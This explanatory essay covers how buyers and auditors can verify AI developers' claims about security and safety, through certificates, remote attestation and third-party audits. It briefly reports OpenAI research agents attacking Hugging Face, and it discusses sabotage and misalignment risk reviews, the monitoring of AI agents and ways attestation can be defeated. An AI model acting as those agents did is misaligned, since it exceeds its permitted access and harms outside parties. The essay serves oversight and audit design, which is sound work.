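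Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and didn't require any member to change anything in response. A disreputable site could therefore buy a better image at little risk. TRUSTe's seal was worse than any audit in the lemons example, because untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have it.

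The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of the sites' earlier behaviour, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version came out, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither figure shows how the sites behaved afterwards. A better objection would have been that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid spyware or large amounts of email, so a site could obey all of them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. In that case, the assessors could have applied the rules correctly, but the seal could still have misled visitors, who seemed to take it as a general sign of good conduct. In 2014 TRUSTe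 settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though with numbers this small the difference from other sites could be chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and stopped accepting new ones before Edelman's paper came out. Careful checking is slow, and certifiers that do it may lose business to less careful ones.

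### Target's certificate and the Delve allegations

In September 2013, assessors certified that Target met PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard for companies that handle payments. About two months later, while the certificate was still current, thieves who had obtained a login from one of Target's contractors began stealing card data. Target's staff failed to act on an alert during the theft.

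Verizon, which investigates card breaches, reported in 2015 that in ten years it had found no breached company that fully met PCI DSS at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because an investigator who knows how the thieves got in can usually find a requirement that the company had broken. Verizon's more useful finding for buyers is that fewer than a third of companies still met the whole standard when it checked them again within a year after they passed.

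The assessors in these cases may have been lenient or unlucky, but a recent dispute over SOC 2 reports involves a more serious accusation, that nobody did the checking. In March 2026 a former client of Delve, a startup that sells software to speed up SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work, published a long attack on the company under a pseudonym. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the startup produced fake evidence and wrote the conclusions for audit firms that approved them without checking. Shnider, who works for the assessment firm Coalfire, reports in *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* (2026) that the allegations include minutes of board meetings that never took place and identical risk assessments in nearly 500 reports. Delve had claimed more than 1,000 customers in January, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

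Delve denies the allegations, saying that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates (IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026)). Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. The startup accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, though this doesn't prove fraud (The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026)).

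One Delve customer was LiteLLM, whose software connects businesses to AI models. After someone put malware into the open-source version of that software, LiteLLM dropped Delve and planned to get new certificates through a competitor, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. The summary gives no evidence that poor auditing let the malware in, and a thorough audit might have missed the weakness. But LiteLLM's customers could no longer rely on the certificates it had shown them.

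Accountants were worried about mass-produced reports at least a month before the allegations against Delve. In an article published in February 2026, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports were identical apart from the client's logo. The AICPA has since told peer reviewers how to look for this. If a firm seems to produce reports suspiciously fast, reviewers should compare several, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A large buyer that holds reports from many suppliers could make the same comparison.

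### Why buyers should still ask for certificates

To earn a certificate honestly, a company has to write down who may access what, keep records, review permissions and fix the problems an assessor finds. Many young companies would put this off indefinitely if customers didn't ask for a certificate. The British government has reported that organisations with the controls in its basic security scheme, Cyber Essentials, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls probably explain some of that difference, but not all of it, because careful companies are more likely to join such a scheme.

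Certificates also save work. Without them, each of a developer's thousands of business customers would have to send its own questionnaire or inspectors, and small customers couldn't afford to. A missing certificate is also informative. If a developer has sold to banks for years and can't produce a Type II report, it has either failed the examination or avoided it. A ten-person startup may lack one only because of the cost. A buyer can reasonably use certificates to rule suppliers out, then choose among the rest on better evidence.

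### How a phone can check a server

A certificate is about how a company behaved in the past. Remote attestation is a cryptographic statement by a computer about which software it is running now. It depends on a processor that can keep a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine, so that even the administrators can't look inside. Engineers call this confidential computing. The check takes five steps:

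1. The company publishes a fingerprint of its server software in a public log. The fingerprint is a number calculated from the whole program, and changing a single character of the program changes the fingerprint.
2. When a server starts, its protected processor calculates the fingerprint of the software it is loading. This is called the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key built into the hardware. It also signs a new encryption key that belongs to this server.
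4. The user's phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, then checks that the measurement is in the public log.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only this server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The log prevents the company from secretly running a special version for one person. Phones accept only versions that are in the log, where researchers can see them, and the company can't delete an entry later without leaving a trace. A phone can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents everything. To confirm one entry, the phone needs only one extra fingerprint for each round of pairing. Twenty rounds are enough for a log of about a million entries (2^20 is 1,048,576).

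Apple announced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed the software to keep nothing after it answers a request, and left out the remote login administrators normally use. An outside company relays each request to hide the user's internet address, which makes it harder to direct one person's requests to a compromised server. Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can examine it and run it on their own Macs, and it offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

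Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in April 2025. Its uses include summarising unread messages. Unlike Apple's service, it runs on other companies' processors, from AMD and Nvidia. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and the reviewers concluded that it strongly limited who could see users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise.

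### What attestation proves

If the hardware works as intended, attestation proves which code handles the data. For a promise such as "we don't keep your request", this is far better evidence than a certificate, because researchers can check whether the code stores requests, and every phone can confirm that a server runs that code before using it.

The five steps don't prove that the code is safe. They would work just as well for a program that sent every chat to an outsider, as long as the company had put the program's fingerprint in the log. Someone still has to examine each version, which is slow work when a company publishes the finished program without all of the source code. Even code that people have read carefully can contain a flaw that lets an attacker in.

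Attestation also doesn't cover the company's other systems, such as its account database, office network and training cluster, so a thief could copy a developer's weights from a research server while the attested chat service ran perfectly. If the service sends part of a request to a search engine, the phone's check doesn't cover the search engine. Most chatbots let people return to old conversations on a different device, so their developers can't simply adopt Apple's rule of keeping nothing. They would have to encrypt the stored chats with a key that only the user holds.

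A developer can also use attestation to protect its weights. It encrypts them and releases the key only to a server whose measurement matches software the developer has approved. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs described such designs in June 2025. An employee who copied the encrypted file could not use it without also getting the key or changing the list of approved software.

All of this relies on the processor's protections. In 2025, several groups of university researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could defeat those protections in widely used Intel and AMD processors. Some groups extracted the secret keys that sign measurements. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the user's phone would accept it.

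Chip makers generally reply that they didn't design these protections to stop someone who can tamper with the machine itself. That is a serious limitation for users of AI services, because the developer and its cloud provider have physical access to the machines, and attestation is supposed to mean that users don't have to trust either of them. The researchers didn't test Apple's servers, so their results don't show whether Private Cloud Compute is vulnerable.

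A buyer should therefore ask who can touch the servers, how the developer would notice tampering, and how quickly it could cancel a stolen key. Apple says it photographs and inspects server components before installation, and that an outside observer monitors part of the process. Somebody has to visit the building to check this, because a phone can't.

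## Carrying out a third-party audit

A third-party audit gives buyers and regulators a conclusion they can use without seeing the confidential evidence behind it. Accountants have long done this for company finances. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed similar audits for frontier AI developers and wrote that audits of the kind they had in mind did not yet exist. Outside assessors have since gained much deeper access to several developers, but they have used it mostly to study how models behave, and much less to check how well a company protects its model weights or its users' chats.

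### Scope and criteria

An audit starts with an agreement about what the auditors will examine. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to carry out a cyberattack;
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting a customer's files;
- information security, which includes theft of weights, research or user data, and sabotage of models;
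- harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every entry that involved a frontier system and did very significant harm. A single audit may cover only one kind of risk, so a buyer who cares about the security of model weights and chats should check that information security is in scope.

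The harder decision is how much of the company to examine. Auditors can assess everything they look at correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". They might study the flagship chatbot but miss a research model with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after they leave. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat might carry it out when an agent program splits the task into many steps. Or the company might secure its public API but leave its training cluster poorly protected, so that a thief could steal the weights and run them without the safeguards the auditors tested.

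Even a thorough audit of ChatGPT would probably have missed the internal service that OpenAI's research model used to reach Hugging Face in July 2026.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and governance. Hardware records can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Governance matters partly because auditors can better judge how far to trust a document if they know who wrote it and under what pressure. Individual audits can still be narrow, which saves money, as long as the auditors state what they left out and don't present their findings as a verdict on the whole company.

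The criteria set out what counts as a pass. An earlier example was the claim that no single employee can copy the weights of an unreleased model out of the training cluster. One criterion for this claim might be that two named people approved every copy made in the past six months, and another that one person tries to copy the weights under supervision and fails. Auditors can draw criteria from laws, technical standards and the company's own policies, but if they use only the company's policy, a company with a weak policy can pass easily. The industry has no accepted, detailed set of criteria for frontier AI, though RAND's lists of protective measures could fill part of this gap for model weights.

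Writing down the tests and pass marks before anyone sees the results makes it harder for either side to change them later. The auditors also need the right to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Otherwise, a company could keep its promise to undergo an audit while steering the auditors away from its worst problems.

### How much confidence an audit can justify

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how sure the auditors can be of their conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that a developer's security is very poor. The costs in the table are loose estimates.

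| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors get | What they have to assume | What they might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | The company's statements are true | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
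| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the company isn't deceiving them | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undeclared training run above an agreed size |
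| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice by several independent teams | The company has no means of evasion unknown to the experts who designed the checks | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but will often miss deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value and can find only glaring gaps. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can find staff ignoring a policy or managers reporting only flattering test results, but they can still miss a system they didn't sample. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, although a reader who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very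 high. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the US and China.

For the claim about copying weights, an AAL-1 auditor might read the access policy and interview the head of security. At AAL-2, auditors would also sample the records of who opened the weights and ask engineers how approval works when staff are busy. An AAL-3 team would watch transfers as they happen. An AAL-4 team would also arrive with little warning and check the hardware for hidden ways to copy the weights.

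Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of annual revenue, though the time its engineers spend answering the auditors' questions may be the larger burden.

### Getting access without creating leaks

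Auditors combine several kinds of evidence because each has its own weakness. Documents record what the company intended, but they may describe a procedure nobody follows. Interviews help reveal whether people follow it, especially if auditors put the same question separately to a manager and to the engineer who does the work. "Tell me about the last time you approved a copy" usually gets a more useful answer than "Do you follow the policy?" Logs record what happened, as long as they are complete. Auditors can also read a system's settings directly, which is more reliable than accepting a screenshot, or run a live test in which they try to break the rule themselves.

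Because an audit exposes a company's secrets to outsiders, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in the company's offices, or on laptops that the company secures and monitors. For the most sensitive material, they point to company mergers, where a small "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files in an isolated room or computer system and takes no part in decisions that could exploit what it learns. The auditors can also divide the work, so that the person who studies the network layout never sees the training methods. Confidentiality agreements make individual auditors and their employers liable for leaks.

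Auditors need to protect their secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train a model to answer them, and the next audit will be much less informative. To help detect this, auditors can plant distinctive strings of text in the questions. A later model that reproduces the strings has probably trained on the test. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried a method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that hides each side's material from the other by running the test inside protected Nvidia processors. So far the method has worked only with small systems that no customer uses.

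If a company refuses to show auditors something without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Milgrom's sceptical customers reason the same way about a salesman's silence, but auditors are in a better position to use this rule because they know exactly what they asked for.

### Sampling the record of who opened the weights

A large developer's staff and software may access its model weights many thousands of times a year, too often for anyone to investigate every access by hand. Auditors therefore compare the person, time and purpose of each access in a random sample with the approvals on file.

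If 1% of the accesses in a log break the rules, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300). If the auditors find none, the rate is probably below 1%, but a log of 100,000 accesses could still contain almost 1,000 violations.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every violation they look at. If they miss half, perhaps because approvals were backdated, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 78% (1 − 0.995^300). Random sampling is also unlikely to detect a single theft. If a log of 100,000 entries contains one malicious copy, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. To detect theft, auditors should search the whole log for suspicious patterns, such as very large transfers or copies to unfamiliar machines. They should use random samples to estimate how common careless violations are.

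A system missing from the log does more damage than any of this. Suppose staff access model weights 100,000 times a year and break the rules 1,000 times, but the log omits an old research cluster where people habitually ignore the approval process.

| | Main systems, in the log | Research cluster, not in the log | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accesses | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Accesses that broke the rules | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
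| Share that broke the rules | 0.06% | 9.5% | 1% |

The true rate is still 1%, but a random sample of 300 log entries now has only about a 15% chance of including a violation. A bigger sample doesn't solve the problem, because auditors who checked all 90,000 entries would find 50 violations and report a rate of 0.06%, about one eighteenth of the real figure. If every violation had taken place on the research cluster, they would report no violations at all.

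Before they sample anything, auditors should test whether the log is complete by checking it against records from other sources. Purchase records and cloud bills can reveal machines missing from the company's inventory, and network counters can reveal copies of a model's weights that the log omits. If the weights take up two terabytes and the log lists 40 full copies, about 80 terabytes should have left the storage system. If the counter reads 100 terabytes, the unexplained 20 terabytes are enough for ten more copies. The cause may be innocent, such as a backup, but the company should be able to show what it was.

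Auditors can also open some files themselves, without warning the people who run the log, and check whether the log records it. If the log randomly missed 10% of accesses, it would have only about a 4% chance of recording all 30 test accesses. This method tests only the routes the auditors know about, and it won't detect an employee carrying a drive out of the building. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and consider it one of the main obstacles to the higher assurance levels.

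### Reply, report and expiry

Before the auditors publish, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors and supply evidence they overlooked. It might, for example, be able to prove that an account was open for nine days when the auditors say 90. But a company may also use this stage to bargain over the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want fixed points at which the company may comment, a written record of what it said, and arbitration for disputes that would otherwise delay the report.

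The audit report should state the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions with the reasons for them, and what the company ought to fix. It should also list anything the auditors didn't examine and explain whether they ran out of money or the company refused access. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full version. The public may get only a summary, which the company can write itself if the auditors confirm it is fair.

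A report should also state when it stops being valid. The finding about copying weights might lapse if the company moved its training to another data centre or changed its approval system. Governance changes slowly enough to review once or twice a year, but a major release or a serious incident should prompt a new check straight away. For settings that change daily, Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring that flags or downgrades the audit's conclusion when the company departs from what the auditors approved. Nobody has yet agreed on how much an AI system can change before an old conclusion no longer applies.

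### Testing models and reviewing companies' arguments

The non-profit METR has published accounts of many assessments at leading developers, and the assessments vary greatly in depth. The shallower ones test what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, because the tasks were no longer hard enough. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

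Other assessments examine a company's argument that its models are safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's case that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits, and they also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

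A favourable conclusion can hide serious criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests, and thought Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crude to reveal much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Someone who read only METR's conclusion would have missed these problems, and an outsider without access to the survey would have struggled to find them.

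METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the company. This avoided the common mistake of assuming that a developer's most capable model is one it has released.

All of these projects concern what models can do, or whether they might act against their developers' wishes. They do not establish whether a thief could steal the weights or an employee could read a user's chats. These subjects overlap with security when the attacker is the model itself. For example, an appendix to the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security and sandboxing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the report alone in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes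 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could judge whether the argument made sense but could not test the controls.

METR came closest to examining information security in a smaller exercise in 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal security systems and its monitoring of AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The exercise provided far better evidence about the systems it tested than a review of documents would have, but it covered only some of Anthropic's systems.

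### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two were METR staff and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days there in total, trying to understand why OpenAI's agents had behaved as they did.

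The investigation did not audit OpenAI's security. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) lists the security firm CrowdStrike separately, as an adviser to OpenAI. Redwood Research adds that the outside researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and that checking the report's claims was outside the scope of their work. Readers who saw these names linked to the incident could easily have assumed that someone independent had confirmed both OpenAI's account and its repairs.

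Redwood Research also disclosed that, apart from any redactions, the researchers edited the text's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. These edits may well have made the text clearer, but they go beyond correcting facts, and readers can't judge their effect without seeing the earlier draft.

Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders continuing access. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that independent evaluators would work inside the company permanently. Nolan reported that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control (*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team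 has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That METR published this disagreement suggests it was free to reach its own conclusions.

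In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

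Amodei's promise and these redactions can both be consistent with the agreement if "editorial control" means control over conclusions. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers still have to trust its judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

| Assessment | What the assessors drew on | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
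| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's scores and answers, one interview, ten working days of API access | Anthropic could review and edit it |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Six days in OpenAI's offices | OpenAI could redact it; METR noted the redactions that mattered |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto it, and did neither |
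| METR on the speed of AI research, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact it, and did so heavily; METR could disclose this |

Developers still decide whether outsiders can assess them. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. This was three days before Amodei's promise, so a company can be unusually open with one assessor while refusing another.

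### Whether AAL-3 is now feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Besides getting access, auditors at these levels have to know that nothing important is missing, keep watching as systems change, and do both without exposing the company's secrets.

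To rule out a hidden training run, for example, auditors would need to account for nearly all of a developer's computing power. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and auditors can tell from its records what 97,000 of them did last month. The other 3,000 may have been idle or broken, or they may have been training something. Brundage and colleagues hope for cryptographic records that tie a finished model to the run that produced it, but researchers haven't made this practical for the largest models. AAL-4 also depends on remote attestation, which someone with physical access to a machine may be able to defeat. Auditors who want to catch a dishonest developer therefore have to inspect the hardware too.

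Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly solves the access problem at one company. Like AAL-3, it puts outsiders inside the company indefinitely, but it had been running for only three weeks when METR published its November assessments. Employee-like access is also narrower than a right to examine anything, since few employees can open every system. AAL-3 requires accredited auditors and an oversight body that sees their unredacted reports, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted in September that no standards for this kind of work existed. METR's published work under the arrangement concerns the speed and risks of AI research, so a buyer can learn little from it about information security. AAL-3 looks closer than it did in January, but reaching it by early 2027 now seems optimistic.

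### Objections from developers and assessors

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier AI, describes three uses for outside assessment: confirming a developer's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum argues that outsiders can complement internal safety work but not replace it, and that developers should bring them in at the times and depths likely to be most informative. Repeating a developer's tests in full can be expensive and may reveal trade secrets, and the results may differ anyway because a model's answers vary from run to run.

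These points are reasonable for model testing, which is all the Forum's report covers, but they apply less well to security. Checking 300 log entries needs little computing power, and the entries don't change when someone reads them again. Letting the developer choose the audit's timing and depth is also a bigger problem for security, because the developer could tidy up before the auditors arrive or keep them away from its weakest system.

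The Frontier Model Forum also notes that few organisations can do this work well. The number of people needed may be fairly small. If an AAL-2 audit takes eight people four months, auditing six developers a year would take 192 person-months, or about 16 full-time staff before leave. The difficulty is finding people who understand large training systems, can investigate a suspicious log and have no financial stake in the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. Penetration testers already have many of the skills needed for security audits, so security auditing could probably expand faster than the study of dangerous model behaviour.

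Findings also become outdated quickly. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models almost four months later, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. Continuous monitoring would help, and so would an expiry date on the report's front page. But findings about a company's habits can remain useful for longer than findings about a model. If staff routinely ignored the approval process in spring, a buyer should want evidence that they had stopped by autumn.

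Auditors can become a route for leaks. In March 2026, thieves stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and ran up substantial charges. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An auditor that works for several developers could become a very attractive target. Keeping evidence on the developer's premises limits what a thief could take from the auditor, but it also makes it easier for the developer to watch what the auditor examines.

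Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, raises a more basic objection, writing in her own name. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge how good the investigators are.

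Her argument is strong for the risks she has in mind, since nobody has a settled way to measure whether a future model would resist human control. Security claims can be much more precise. For example, a competent auditor can largely determine whether one employee could copy the weights. The evidence is harder to publish, though, because a list of the ways an employee nearly succeeded would help the next thief. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the auditor's judgement more for security than for model behaviour.

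Box-ticking may be the hardest problem to avoid, because a company that knows the criteria can satisfy them without becoming more secure. Written standards can also take years to change, while AI systems change within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals of an audit but letting the methods change, and letting auditors choose some attacks of their own in addition to the standard tests. For example, a company that knows auditors will sample its approval records can make sure that every copy has two signatures, but it will find it harder to prepare for an auditor who sits at an engineer's desk and tries to take the weights.

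## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor who manages to copy a developer's model weights has to report this to the company that hired them, and that company then decides whether to hire them again. Assessors can also depend on a developer that pays them no fee. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that this changed METR's findings, but an investigator that can't afford such access has to rely on the company it is investigating to waive the charge.

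### Why auditors go easy on their clients

Suppose an audit earns the auditor a profit of $200,000 a year, and a satisfied client usually stays for another five years. If a critical report makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave, that report costs the auditor $500,000 on average. A dishonest report could cost more if discovered, but if the chance of discovery is only 2%, the resulting loss would have to exceed $25 million for honesty to be more profitable. If a second team re-checked a fifth of all audits and always spotted false reports, a loss of $2.5 million would be enough.

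An auditor can favour a client without being bribed, by accepting a weak explanation, describing a serious flaw as minor or stopping work a day early. The pressure to do this is greater in a small market. An auditor that specialises in frontier developers may have only six possible clients, so losing one could cost it a sixth of its income.

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and it collapsed after the fraud came out. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which supports AI audits, cites the case to show how much auditors depend on their reputations. But Andersen had one of the best reputations in the business, and the risk of losing it didn't stop the firm from approving Enron's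 accounts.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order has required many polluting plants there to hire a private auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, but the rules were otherwise strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

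Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some people said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors must often have skipped measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system made four changes:

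1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

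Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning those plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
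| Particulate readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported illegal levels of particulates in only 7% of cases, while the colleges found them in 59%. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that were within the limit but not low enough to look suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

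Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the plant had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement can't have come only from better firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raised that system's average. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

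The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than one and a half times the limit.

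Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no comparison group had the other three changes without it. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated the new system's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

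### What would carry over to AI developers

The conflict of interest is almost the same in AI security audits. The audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. Their results also show that certificates, tenure limits and the threat of disqualification can all fail when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

Measuring the auditors' accuracy would be much harder. A college could put its instruments in the same chimney and compare two numbers, but if a second team can't break into a training cluster that the first team broke into, the first team may have been more skilful, or the developer may have fixed the flaw. Re-checks would work best on evidence that doesn't change, such as a saved copy of the access log that the first auditor sampled. A second auditor could re-examine the same 300 entries and check 300 new ones.

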